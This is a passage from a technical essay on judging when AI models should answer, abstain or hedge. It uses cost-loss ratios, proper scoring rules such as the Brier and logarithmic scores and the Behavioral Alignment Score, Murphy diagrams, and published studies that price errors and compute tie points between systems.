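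Users do better looking everything up than relying on the model when α is below about 0.28 without the check, or about 0.13 with it. These limits are the model's error rates on the questions it answered, 28/99 and 9/70. The check therefore reduces errors for people who already benefit from the model, and also makes it useful to people with α between about 0.13 and 0.28, who would otherwise do better without it.

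A high abstention rate doesn't guarantee this kind of usefulness. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the questions in the same study, but more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. Anyone with α below about 0.57 would therefore have done better to look everything up.

The curves also show how to avoid choosing. The check turns about 29 answers per 100 into abstentions, and about 10 of those 29 answers are right. Suppose the model gave them all with a note that its two attempts disagreed. Users with α above 0.66 could rely on these answers, users between 0.13 and 0.66 could look them up, and users below 0.13 could look up everything. Each user's expense would then be roughly the lowest in their row of the table, even though everyone got the same responses.

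### What a hedge is worth

A note that two attempts disagreed is a hedge with two levels. An example with three levels shows more clearly how much hedges are worth, and to whom. Suppose a model can sort its answers into three groups by how likely they are to be right. Half of the answers have a 95% chance of being right, 30% have a 70% chance, and 20% have a 30% chance. Overall, the model is right 74.5% of the time.

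A user with α = 0.5 should rely on any answer with more than a 50% chance of being right. If the model marks each answer with its confidence level, this user relies on the top two groups and checks the last one. Errors in the top two groups add 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.115 to the user's expected loss, and checks add 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, for a total of 0.215.

If the model gives the same answers without marks, the user has to treat them all alike. Relying on all of them gives an average loss of 0.255, the overall error rate, which is still better than the loss of 0.5 from checking them all.

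If the model withholds every answer with less than an 80% chance of being right, the user relies on the top group, at a loss of 0.025, and has to look up the other half, at a loss of 0.25, for a total of 0.275. This user would be better off with a model that answers everything and gives no sign of its uncertainty.

The table repeats the calculation for other users, assuming each takes the available option with the smallest loss. The row for α = 0.98 represents the programmer with a reliable set of tests.

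| α | Levels marked | Unmarked | Withheld below 80% | Looking everything up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.255 | 0.255 | 0.515 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.215 | 0.255 | 0.275 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.2 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

At α = 0.2, the user's threshold is 80%, the same as the model's. Withholding now works as well as marking, because the model withholds exactly the answers this user would have checked. Without marks, the user's best option is to look everything up, because an error rate of 25.5% is too high to accept.

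At α = 0.02, the user needs more than 98% confidence. Even the best group doesn't reach that, so the model is worth nothing to this user in any form. But the withholding model may be more dangerous if the user assumes that any answer it gives is safe. Relying on those answers would raise the user's loss from 0.02 to 0.035. If the answers were marked 95%, the user could at least see that they fall short.

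The harm from abstaining at someone else's threshold is therefore asymmetrical. If a model's threshold is too high for a user, it withholds answers that the user would have been right to rely on, and the user can't recover them. At α = 0.5, looking up a withheld answer from the 70% group means a loss of 0.5, while relying on it would have meant an average loss of 0.3. These answers make up 30% of the total, so the user loses an extra 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 per question, which is the whole difference between 0.275 and 0.215.

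If the threshold is too low, the user gets too many doubtful answers but can still check them. Lowering the threshold from 80% to 50% would reduce the loss for the user with α = 0.5 to 0.215, the same as with marking. But it would raise the loss for the user with α = 0.2 from 0.125 to 0.155, because this user could no longer tell the 70% answers from the 95% ones. No single threshold does as well as marking for both users.

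Marks can't make any user worse off as long as they are accurate and users follow the cost-loss rule. The proof is the same as for weather forecasts. Within each group of answers with the same mark, the user's expected expense is the smaller of α and the chance of error, and no other policy can do better. But marks add nothing for users with α below 0.05, who check everything anyway, or above 0.7, who rely on everything. The gain over unmarked answers is largest when α equals the model's error rate of 0.255, where the expense falls from 0.255 to about 0.15. Weather forecasts also give the largest gain when α equals the base rate.

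Inaccurate marks can easily reverse these results. Suppose the answers marked 95% are right only 80% of the time. A user with α = 0.1 will rely on them, at an average loss of 0.2 per answer, and check the rest, at a loss of 0.1 each. The user's average loss is then 0.15 per question, which is 50% more than the 0.1 they would lose by looking everything up without the model.

Another reason to withhold some answers, according to Kalai and colleagues, is that some users disregard warnings of low confidence. In the example, a user with α = 0.2 who relies on every answer, whatever its mark, loses 0.255, twice as much as with the model that withholds. The case for marking answers therefore depends partly on how people respond to hedges.

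A model that can't judge its own answers may still be able to offer useful hedges. Palmer and Richardson describe how forecasters can "dress" a single forecast with probabilities based on its past errors. This makes the forecast more valuable, although the ensemble is still better at medium range. Similarly, the developer of a pharmacy tool could record how often the tool has been right about each type of question and show that figure with the answer. If the tool had been right 99.8% of the time about common doses and 90% of the time about drug interactions, the pharmacist with α = 0.01 could rely on it for common doses and check only the interactions.

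## How the choice of users to weight separates the scoring rules

A value curve gives a separate result for each kind of user, but a developer choosing between two models, or training one, usually needs a single number. To get one, the developer has to average over users, which means deciding how much weight to give users at each cost-loss ratio. The resulting averages are proper scores. The Brier score and the logarithmic score add up the same cost-loss payoffs but weight the users differently.

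### From users' payoffs to a proper score

Murphy found the first example in 1966. Richardson explains it with the Brier skill score, which compares forecasts with always stating the base rate. A score of 0 means no improvement and 1 means perfect forecasts. Murphy showed that if users are spread evenly over all cost-loss ratios from 0 to 1, the score equals their total saving from the forecasts as a share of what perfect forecasts would save them.

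The earlier rain forecasts can serve as an example. It rained on 20% of the days with a dry forecast and on 60% of the days with a wet one. If the forecaster states those percentages, the Brier score is 0.18, compared with 0.21 for saying 30% every day. The skill score is 0.03/0.21, or 14%, so evenly spread users would get 14% of the possible savings. (Palmer and Richardson describe the skill score as the average of the value curve, which is slightly loose. The average height of the curve here is only 8%, because it counts users who could save very little as much as users who could save a lot.)

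The same reasoning works for AI answers and for any weights. As before, let q be the model's stated confidence, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A user with threshold t relies on the answer when q is above t. Compared with checking, this user gains 1 − t if the answer is right and loses t if it is wrong, in units of L, so the gain is y − t in both cases. Users with thresholds above q check the answer and gain nothing. If w(t) is the weight on users with threshold t, the weighted total is

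score = ∫ (y − t) w(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = q.

Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. Each user who relies on it gains p − t on average. As the model raises its stated confidence q, users with higher thresholds start relying on the answer. This helps users with t below p and hurts those with t above p, so the expected total is largest when q = p. The score is therefore proper whatever the weights are, and strictly proper if every range of thresholds has some weight. If the weights leave a gap, a model whose true confidence falls in the gap can report any other number in it without lowering its expected score.

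Conversely, under mild conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of cost-loss payoffs, plus an amount that doesn't depend on the stated confidence. This result is usually named after the statistician Mark Schervish, who published it in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989). Shuford, Albert and Massengill had found the integral form of this result in 1966, and Schervish recognized the integral as a sum over decisions with different cost-loss ratios.

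The weights are easy to find for a score built by Savage's recipe, which starts from an upward-bending curve G(p). The weight on threshold t is how sharply the curve bends there:

w(t) = G″(t).

The curve for a confidence target is straight except for one corner, so all the weight is on users at that corner. Accuracy puts all its weight on users with t = 0. The four views on scoring therefore share one formula. Accuracy and a fixed penalty each count a single kind of user, a strictly proper score counts some users in every part of the range of t, and a value curve shows the payoffs before any weighting.

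Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, applies the theorem to the philosophical question of how to measure the distance between a belief and the truth. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of rain may later have to decide whether to take an umbrella, whether to drive instead of walking, or whether to accept a bet, but doesn't yet know which. Averaging the losses over the decisions this person expects to face gives a proper score, and the mix of decisions determines which proper score it is.

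This also explains what is wrong with unsquared distance, the improper score mentioned earlier. Suppose someone will draw one ball at random from an urn that holds a red, a green and a blue ball, and error is the sum of that distance over the three colors. A person who gives each color a one-in-three chance has an error of 4/3. A person who gives every color no chance has an error of only 1, whichever ball is drawn, even though no mix of cost-loss users would prefer the second person's beliefs.

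### Three ways of counting users

The simplest choice is to fix L and spread the costs C evenly between 0 and L. The weight is then 1 at every threshold, and the score is

yq − q²/2 = ½[y − (q − y)²].

The derivation gives an economic meaning to the reward that Damani and colleagues used in training, which is one point for a right answer minus the Brier score. That reward is twice the average saving of evenly spread users.

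The Brier score lacks the point for a right answer because it measures a shortfall instead of a gain. The shortfall is relative to a user who knows which answers are right, relies on those and checks the rest. A user who follows the stated confidence falls short of this by (q − y)²/2 on average, which is half the Brier score. Gains and shortfalls rank weather forecasters identically, since all forecasters face the same weather. They can rank AI models differently, because a model that gives wrong answers at 0% confidence has no shortfall but also saves nobody a check. A score for AI answers should therefore count gains.

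The second choice is to fix C and spread the thresholds t evenly between 0 and 1. In units of C, relying on a right answer gains 1 and relying on a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), the familiar error penalty λ. Adding these up over all thresholds below q gives

right: q
wrong: q + ln(1 − q).

This is the Behavioral Alignment Score, which *BAS* introduced for language models. It averages the scores a model would get on benchmarks with every possible confidence target if it answered whenever its stated confidence was above the target. When the score is converted to units of L, its weight is 1/(1 − t).

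The logarithmic score gives each threshold a weight of 1/[t(1 − t)]. For a right answer, the shortfall comes from users with thresholds above q, who each pay 1 − t for a check they didn't need:

∫ (1 − t)/[t(1 − t)] dt, from q to 1, = −ln q.

For a wrong answer, it comes from users with thresholds below q, who each lose t more than a check would have cost:

∫ t/[t(1 − t)] dt, from 0 to q, = −ln(1 − q).

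Because of these weights, no finite credit for right answers can repair this score the way Damani and colleagues repaired the Brier score. Turning the shortfall into a gain requires crediting each right answer with what a perfectly informed user would save. With logarithmic weights, that credit is the integral of 1/t from 0 to 1, which is infinite.

The table shows how much weight each score gives four of the earlier users, relative to the trivia player. All payoffs are in units of L.

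| Score | Weight at t | Programmer with tests (t = 0.02) | Trivia player (t = 0.5) | User with t = 0.9 | Pharmacist (t = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Behavioral Alignment Score | 1/(1 − t) | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 50 |
| Logarithmic | 1/[t(1 − t)] | 13 | 1 | 2.8 | 25 |

The logarithmic score gives equal total weight to ranges of λ that span the same ratio, so users with penalties between 1 and 10 count as much in total as those with penalties between 10 and 100, or between 0.1 and 1. It gives heavy weight to both ends of the scale, while the Behavioral Alignment Score gives heavy weight only to the cautious end.

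In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues place accuracy at a cost-loss ratio of 1/2 instead of 1 because they study classifiers that must answer yes or no. For these classifiers, accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, whereas for systems that can abstain, it treats an error and an abstention as equally bad.

### Why fixing the cost of a check punishes confident errors

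When C is fixed, a user's loss is L = C/(1 − t), which grows without limit as t approaches 1. If thresholds are spread evenly, half of the users lose at most twice the cost of a check when they rely on a wrong answer, but 1% lose more than 100 times that cost, and 0.01% lose more than 10,000 times. Each tenfold range of losses contains about a tenth as many users as the range below it, so each range adds about the same amount to the total, and the average loss is infinite.

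The table compares the points for one answer when L is fixed and when C is fixed.

| Stated confidence | L fixed, if right | L fixed, if wrong | C fixed, if right | C fixed, if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.48 | −0.32 | 0.80 | −0.81 |
| 95% | 0.50 | −0.45 | 0.95 | −2.05 |
| 99% | 0.50 | −0.49 | 0.99 | −3.62 |
| 99.99% | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 | −8.21 |

When L is fixed, one wrong answer at full confidence cancels one right answer. When C is fixed, a wrong answer at 99.99% confidence cancels about eight right ones, and more than half of that penalty comes from the 1% of users with thresholds above 0.99.

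Whether to hold the loss or the gain fixed depends on what users have in common. Flores and colleagues argue for fixing the loss, using prostate cancer screening as an example. Patients may agree on the value of survival but disagree about how bad the side effects of treatment are, so the burden of this precaution varies from patient to patient. Flores and colleagues object to averaging net benefit over thresholds because it holds the gain from a correctly treated patient constant, even when patients feel very differently about the treatment. The Behavioral Alignment Score is an average of this kind, in which relying on an answer takes the place of treatment.

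The objection seems weaker for AI answers. The trivia player and the pharmacist might spend the same two minutes looking something up and differ mainly in how much an error would harm them, so holding C fixed suits that case fairly well. The even spread of thresholds is harder to defend because it implies an infinite average loss.

Giving all users the same L and spreading their cost-loss ratios evenly on a logarithmic scale produces exactly the same formula, so the formula alone doesn't determine which description of users is right. On that scale, ratios between 0.01 and 0.1 count as much as those between 0.1 and 1. A developer who thinks the low ratios are this important could use the score without believing that everyone's checks cost the same.

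### The Behavioral Alignment Score in practice

*BAS* reports the score for 12 models on three benchmarks: SimpleQA, multiple-choice medical questions from MedQA, and competition mathematics from the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. The researchers asked each model to give its answer and confidence together. The models include GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3, which are well behind current models, so the results are more useful for understanding the score than for judging today's models.

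A positive score means that users who followed the stated confidence would do better, on average, than if they checked everything. All 12 models scored between 0.39 and 0.76 on MedQA and below zero on SimpleQA. DeepSeek-R1's 0.76 on MedQA means that its average user would save about three-quarters of a check per question.

Some pairs of models had almost the same calibration error and very different scores.

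| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Behavioral Alignment Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Llama 3.3 | 19.4% | 0.68 | −2.97 |
| SimpleQA | Mistral Medium | 20.2% | 0.69 | −1.26 |
| AIME | Llama 3.3 | 8.3% | 0.53 | −3.81 |
| AIME | Mistral Medium | 30.0% | 0.55 | −1.42 |

The AIME pair also differs a lot in accuracy, so the SimpleQA pair is the better evidence. On SimpleQA, the two models were about equally accurate and about equally good at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones, but Llama 3.3 gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 100%. When the confidence in a wrong answer rises from 95% to 100%, calibration error barely changes, but the Behavioral Alignment Score's penalty grows about fourfold.

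The factor of four depends on where the researchers capped confidence. They chose 99.99% because a wrong answer at 100% would score minus infinity. In cost-loss terms, the cap leaves out users who would lose more than 10,000 times the cost of a check. The lowest scores largely reflect this cap. Microsoft's Phi-4 got 15% of the AIME problems right and scored −6.52. A model with the same accuracy that always claimed certainty would score −6.8 with this cap, −2.9 with a cap of 99%, and −10.7 with a cap of 99.9999%.

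Recalibration removed most of the penalty. The researchers used 1,000 SimpleQA questions to learn how often each model was right at each stated confidence, then corrected its confidence on another 1,000. Llama 3.3's score rose from −2.97 to 0.024 and Phi-4's from −3.63 to 0.004. Recalibrating on just 50 questions raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B from −0.66 to about zero.

These gains are smaller than they look, because a score near zero means that users do about as well by checking every answer. A model that always gave its overall accuracy, p, as its confidence would score p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). That would be 0.020 for Llama 3.3 and 0.004 for Phi-4, almost exactly what they got after recalibration. Recalibration stopped the models from misleading users, but their confidence still did little to show which answers were right.

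Asking for three candidate answers with a probability for each, and using the most likely one, also raised scores. Llama 3.3's score rose to −0.25 with little change in accuracy. All five models in this test improved but remained below zero.

### How much it differs from the logarithmic score

*BAS* presents its Behavioral Alignment Score as structurally different from the logarithmic score, which treats overconfidence and underconfidence symmetrically. In one of its invented examples, two models each get one question right and one wrong. The first gives both answers 99.9% confidence and the second gives both 0.1%. Both models have a logarithmic score of 3.45, but the first has a Behavioral Alignment Score of −2.45 and the second has 0.0005.

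The weights explain this result. Almost every user of the second model checks both answers, so almost nobody gains or loses anything compared with always checking. The logarithmic score penalizes the second model heavily because it gives a lot of weight to users with thresholds near 0, who would have gained from the right answer, while the Behavioral Alignment Score gives those users little weight.

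In the study's real results, however, the two scores were highly correlated. This is because, when q is close to 1, the Behavioral Alignment Score for an answer is close to 1 minus its logarithmic score, whether the answer is right or wrong. The overconfident model in the example fits this relation (1 − 3.45 = −2.45). If models state high confidence in nearly everything, as most of these did on SimpleQA, the two scores will rank them in much the same way. The difference between the scores should matter more for models that are sometimes too cautious.

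The researchers also scored three models with weights of 2t and 3t², which count cautious users more than evenly spread thresholds do. DeepSeek-R1 came first, Grok-3 second and GPT-4o third on all three benchmarks under every weighting. On AIME, GPT-4o's score fell from −5.1 to −13.6 as cautious users counted more, while the other two models' scores stayed positive.

This test is limited because it compares only three models and both alternatives shift weight toward users whom the original score already counts heavily. Weights that favor users with low thresholds would have been more likely to change the ranking. Finding out whether any weights could change it requires comparing the models user by user.

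### When the weights do not matter

In *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) propose the Murphy diagram for this purpose. It plots each forecaster's average shortfall at every cost-loss ratio. Similar plots go back to Thompson and Brier in 1955 and to Murphy in 1977. If one forecaster's curve is at least as low as another's everywhere, that forecaster does at least as well under every proper score, because each score is a weighted sum of points on the curve. If the curves cross, which forecaster scores better depends on the weights.

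Two hypothetical AI models illustrate a crossing. Both get 70 of 100 questions right and state their confidence honestly. Model A is good at identifying its bad answers, and gives 85% confidence to 80 answers and 10% to the other 20. Model B is good at identifying its best answers, and gives 98% to 50 answers and 42% to the other 50. The table shows how much users save per question, in units of L, compared with checking every answer. It uses savings instead of shortfalls because, as explained earlier, AI models choose their own answers.

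| Threshold t | α | Saving with Model A | Saving with Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

Model A is better for users with thresholds between 0.1 and 0.63, and Model B for those between 0.63 and 0.98. Accuracy and calibration error don't distinguish the models. Model A has the better Brier score (0.120 against 0.132, where lower is better). Model B has a slightly better logarithmic score (0.39 against 0.40, where lower is better) and a clearly better Behavioral Alignment Score (0.50 against 0.45, where higher is better). Each score is strictly proper and both models report their true confidence, so the rankings differ only because the scores weight users differently.

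Crossings can be very common. Ehm and colleagues plotted the scores of ten forecasters who gave probabilities for 21 world events, using artificial data modeled on a public forecasting survey. Only three of the 45 pairs had one forecaster who was at least as good as the other at every ratio. One forecaster had the best score over a wide range of ratios, but four others each had the sole best score at some ratio. With only 21 events, some of these crossings could easily be due to chance.

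They also compare two forecasters whose curves do not cross, a survey of professional economists and a statistical model based on interest rates. Both estimated the chance that the US economy was shrinking in the current quarter. Over 186 quarters, the economists had the lower curve at every ratio, so the choice between the two did not depend on how users were weighted, but the gap was statistically clear only at low ratios.

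In theory, a forecaster that knows everything another does will match or beat it at every ratio, provided both make perfect use of what they know. This doesn't apply to models A and B, because each knows something the other doesn't. Real AI models also make imperfect use of what they know, so a newer model with broader knowledge can still be worse for some users.

Ehm and colleagues note that when an event has three or more outcomes, proper scores no longer reduce to a single family of simple decisions that one can plot along a line. On a multiple-choice test, one can therefore draw a Murphy diagram for whether a model's chosen answer is right, but generally not for a score of its probabilities on all four options.

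### Counting only plausible users

Spreading users evenly over all ratios can give a low score to a forecast that is valuable to the people who need it. Richardson gives the example of forecasts, made five days ahead, that more than 20 mm of rain would fall in a day. That much rain fell on about 2% of occasions. The Brier skill score was only 0.06, although the forecasts gave some users about 60% of the value of perfect ones. Nearly all the value went to users with low ratios, who make up a small part of an even spread.

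The weights can also affect how large an ensemble a forecasting center decides to build. In Richardson's idealized study, the Brier skill score improved little once an ensemble had 30 to 50 members. When he gave more weight to users with low ratios and considered an event with a 1% base rate, ensembles of several hundred members had potential benefits. He thought low ratios were more likely in practice, though few studies had measured them.

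The medical researchers Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers made a similar complaint in 2017, that the Brier score counts thresholds no doctor would use. Flores and colleagues reproduced their simulated comparison, in which 20% of patients have a disease. A test that rarely raises false alarms had the best Brier score, 0.14. A test that rarely misses a case scored 0.41, much worse than the 0.20 for assuming that nobody is ill. Yet for doctors who would intervene at a 5% risk, the test with few misses had the highest net benefit, 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the test with few false alarms.

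Flores and colleagues respond by keeping the Brier score but averaging shortfalls evenly over only the cost-loss ratios that someone has judged plausible, say from a to b. To compute this bounded score, they raise any stated probability below a to a and lower any above b to b. They then take the Brier score of the adjusted probabilities, subtract the Brier score that perfect forecasts would get after the same adjustment, and divide the difference by b − a. The result is twice the average shortfall, a factor of two that their main theorem omits but their proof includes. Over the range from 5% to 20%, the test with few misses scores 0.12 and the one with few false alarms 0.18, so the ranking reverses.

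The bounded score is proper but not strictly proper, because it gives no weight to users outside the range. This is harmless as long as the range includes everyone who will use the forecast.

The same kind of reversal occurred in a case with real patients. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women whose risk of breast cancer is high enough, but guidelines have set the threshold at 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Flores and colleagues compared four prediction models, one of which they had tuned for decisions at a 2% risk. The tuned model had the worst Brier score over all ratios, 0.042 against 0.026 for each of the others, but the best score when only thresholds between 1.66% and 3% counted. It stayed first when the range changed slightly, but fell to last as the range widened toward 0 to 1.

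Someone still has to choose the range and decide whether to spread the weight evenly within it. Other researchers have proposed smooth distributions that peak at the most likely ratio. Flores and colleagues prefer a simple lower and upper limit because experts can often say which thresholds are too low or too high, but can rarely say how tightly the rest cluster around a typical value.

Knowing the limits of users' thresholds can also make it unnecessary to weight the thresholds in between. If the developer of a pharmacy tool knows only that its users' thresholds lie between 0.8 and 0.97, it can still choose Model B, which is better than Model A at every threshold in that range.

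## Whether a user's stakes fit one ratio and can be measured

The developer of a pharmacy tool can probably name a plausible range of thresholds, because all its users are pharmacists. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot serves both pharmacists and trivia players, and often can't tell which is asking. This is the main reason Kalai and colleagues call penalties matched to real harm impractical.

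Defenders of value curves reply that a curve shows the result at every cost-loss ratio, so nobody has to pick a single ratio. This works well when users can choose a system for themselves. NCAR's online tool, for instance, lets people enter their own costs before it compares weather models. The approach works less well when one model has to serve everyone and the models' curves cross.

### When the curves cross

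On AA-Omniscience v1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 are equally good at α ≈ 0.65. Even with the curve, a developer who can offer only one of them has to know enough about users' stakes to judge whether most users are above or below 0.65.

The developer does not need to know α exactly. A user loses 0.17 − 0.26α more per question with Claude Fable 5.1 than with Gemini 4 Carbon, in units of L, so the two models are equally good when α is about 0.65. It is hardest to tell which model is better near that value, and there the choice hardly matters. If the developer thinks α is 0.6 when it is really 0.7, they will pick the wrong model, but users will lose only about 0.01L per question. Picking the wrong model matters much more for a user with α = 0.25, who would lose about 0.1L more per question with Claude Fable 5.1, or two-fifths of the cost of a check.

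The crossing can also move between kinds of question. One day ahead, the ensemble that Almeida and colleagues built served more users than their single forecast. At seven or more days ahead, the ensemble's value for unusually warm temperatures shifted to users with low ratios, while the single forecast kept a little value for users with ratios above about 0.3. A user whose stakes stay the same may therefore need a different system for next week than for tomorrow.

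### Assumed and elicited ratios

Meteorologists have often assumed a distribution of ratios instead of measuring one. The simplest assumption is the even spread behind the Brier skill score, and *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) uses this spread to describe a forecast's value to all potential users. In 2001 Wilks proposed weighting the ratios by a beta distribution, a curve that can peak wherever the analyst thinks most users' ratios lie.

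*GenCast* focuses on ratios of about 0.01 to 0.2, which are more typical for severe weather according to examples that Katz and Murphy collected in 1997. But we can infer little about people who ask chatbots questions from evidence about storms and heatwaves.

*Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023) ties the ratio to the event, with smaller ratios for rarer events. This makes some sense, since few people would pay much to prepare for something that almost never happens. However, a value curve peaks where the ratio equals the base rate, so assuming that ratios follow base rates places users close to the peak. The same assumption would make hedges in AI answers look more valuable, because they help most when α equals the model's error rate.

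*The Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, by Farkas, Linsenmeier and colleagues, reviews 175 journal articles and 15 policy reports on agriculture, energy, transport and disaster management. Most of the studies use theoretical models, and their estimates of the monetary benefits differ by several orders of magnitude even within a subsector. Ratios might vary less than benefits do, because a large farm and a small one can have the same C/L.

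In medicine, an evaluator can ask doctors about thresholds in terms they already use. A doctor who would order at most ten biopsies to find one cancer has a threshold of 10%. A similar question for users of AI is how many answers they would check to catch one error. Checking n answers costs nC and catching the error saves L, so the most they should accept is

n = L/C = 1/α.

The ratio is 2 for the trivia player and 100 for the pharmacist. Experts can still disagree about a single decision. For example, tamoxifen guidelines set thresholds ranging from 1.66% to 3%.

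C is probably easier to measure than L. A researcher can measure C by timing people while they check answers and multiplying by what their time is worth. Measuring L requires working out what happens after an error that nobody catches.

### Pricing errors in dollars

In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) try to measure stakes by charging each AI response, in dollars, for its running cost, its delay, any error and any abstention. The price of an error or an abstention is the most that the organization using the model would pay to avoid one. If the running cost and delay are the same whether the model answers or abstains, α is the price of an abstention divided by the price of an error.

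Their worked example is medical diagnosis. They start with an average malpractice payout of about $500,000 and estimate how often a diagnostic error leads to a lawsuit:

P(lawsuit | error) = P(error | lawsuit) × P(lawsuit) / P(error).

About two-thirds of lawsuits involve a real error. A doctor faces roughly one lawsuit per 100,000 diagnoses, and Zellinger and Thomson assume that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. The chance that an error leads to a lawsuit is therefore (2/3 × 1/100,000)/(1/100), or 1 in 1,500, and the price of an error is $500,000/1,500 ≈ $333. (They also give the price as about $1,000, which doesn't match their own calculation.)

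The $333 price depends heavily on the assumed error rate, and would fall to $67 if one diagnosis in 20 were wrong. It also leaves out most of the harm, because by this estimate 1,499 of every 1,500 errors lead to no lawsuit and so cost the doctor nothing, whatever they do to the patient. The $333 is at best an estimate of the doctor's stakes, and a patient using the same tool could have a much lower α.

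Suppose that checking a diagnosis takes five minutes of someone's time at $60 an hour, or $5. Then α is 0.015 if an error costs $333 and 0.005 if it costs $1,000, so the thresholds are 98.5% and 99.5%. An answer with a 99% chance of being right is good enough to rely on at the lower L but not at the higher one, so a threefold disagreement about L changes the decision.

### Ranking questions by harm

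Lei and colleagues try to measure harm for each of the 15,000 questions in their benchmark. AI judges look at four questions at a time and pick the one where a model's failure would have the most serious consequences and the one where it would have the least serious. A statistical model turns these choices into a score for each question, which the researchers convert into a cost. They also have people judge some of the questions to see whether the AI judges agree with them.

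Comparisons like these can show that a wrong dose is worse than a wrong algebra answer, but they are weaker evidence of how much worse. Judges would pick the dose question every time whether the error was ten times as bad or a thousand times as bad, so the size of the gap depends heavily on how the researchers convert scores into costs. The researchers also assign costs to questions rather than users, so a wrong answer could get the same penalty whether the person asking was a student revising for an exam or a pharmacist filling a prescription.

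Even rough estimates of the harm errors do can show that the better model depends on the stakes. Of the questions that had an answer, GPT-5.6 Sol got 75% right and Gemini 3.6 Flash 62%. GPT-5.6 Sol did better in subjects where errors did little harm, but it lost more where they did serious harm, because it answered more often. On the benchmark's overall measure, which runs from 0 to 1, Gemini 3.6 Flash led by 0.82 to 0.73. Some of this lead has little to do with how the researchers weighted harm, because half of the benchmark consists of questions a model should decline, and Gemini 3.6 Flash declined 92% of these against 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

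### Reporting the ratio at which two systems tie

An evaluator can avoid estimating harm by reporting the ratio at which two systems tie. Suppose the systems have wrong-answer rates w₁ and w₂ and abstention rates a₁ and a₂, and the second is the more cautious. Their expenses are equal when

α = (w₁ − w₂)/(a₂ − a₁).

The cautious system is better for users whose ratio α is below the value at which the systems tie. These users don't need to know their exact α, only that it is below that value.

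Zellinger and Thomson report ties as prices. On difficult math problems, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were better than ordinary models once an error cost more than $0.01. This assumed that delay was free. When each minute of delay cost $10, the tie rose to $10. An organization that prices its errors at $333 and one that prices them at $1,000 would both choose the reasoning model, so here the threefold disagreement is harmless. (The models date from 2025 and the test was mathematics, so this is only an illustration for medicine.)

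The error price at which two systems tie can also differ widely between similar designs. Zellinger and Thomson tested systems in which a small model passes questions to a large one when it is unsure. Using the large model alone was typically better once an error cost as little as $0.10. But with Llama 3.1 405B as the smaller model, the combined system stayed ahead until errors cost $10,000. When the price of an error is uncertain, they recommend listing the best system for a range of prices, and they note that the same system is often best across a wide range.

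A tie calculated from a small sample can look more certain than it is. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, studied AI judges, which are models that compare two candidate answers and choose the better one. Each decision combined four votes, and the judge abstained if neither candidate came out ahead. The researchers lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 1 to 0. For a judge based on Qwen3.6-27B, this cut wrong decisions by 12.8 per 100 but added 14.7 abstentions. The change in average loss was

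−0.128 + 0.147α,

which is zero at α = 0.872.

By this estimate, nearly every user should prefer the lower temperature, but the 95% confidence band shows a clear advantage only for α below 0.165. Between 0.165 and 0.872, the data favor the lower temperature but don't rule out the opposite. The band also covers only chance variation in the votes on 40 particular pairs of answers, so the uncertainty for new pairs is greater.

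The figure of 0.872 also depends on how the judge handles an even split between the candidates. Tossing a coin is wrong half the time, so its expected loss is 0.5, and users with α above 0.5 should prefer it to an abstention. The results imply that if the judge tosses a coin on even splits, lowering the temperature cuts wrong decisions by about 3 per 100 and the remaining abstentions by 5, which helps users at every ratio. Users with α near 0.872 would therefore have had no reason to use the rule behind that figure, which is to abstain on an even split.

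Knowing the ratio can still help. On 120 new pairs, Feng and colleagues chose between one vote and four separately for each abstention penalty. Averaged over penalties from 0 to 1, this lowered the loss by 3 points per 100 decisions compared with always using one vote.

*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) gives enough data to calculate a tie on two question sets. In its method, a model lists the information it needs to answer a question, rates its confidence in each item, and answers only if its average confidence is at least 0.9. Şenol compared this with ordinary step-by-step prompting, where the model always had to answer. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published rates.

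| Test | Wrong, ordinary prompting | Wrong, self-questioning | Withheld | Tie with ordinary prompting | Tie with checking everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, 11 models | 13.1% | 8.9% | 12.3% | α ≈ 0.34 | α ≈ 0.10 |
| Natural Questions, 5 models | 41.2% | 27.4% | 17.0% | α ≈ 0.81 | α ≈ 0.33 |

On TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions, models had got only 31.3% of the questions they withheld wrong under ordinary prompting. By Chow's reasoning, withholding those answers benefits only users with α below 0.313. This threshold differs slightly from the 0.34 in the table because self-questioning also changes some of the answers it doesn't withhold, and because both figures are averages over 11 models.

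On TruthfulQA, self-questioning is therefore best for users with α between about 0.10 and 0.34. Şenol considers the method especially relevant to fields such as healthcare, but not a substitute for professional review. On these figures, a pharmacist with α = 0.01 should still check every answer.

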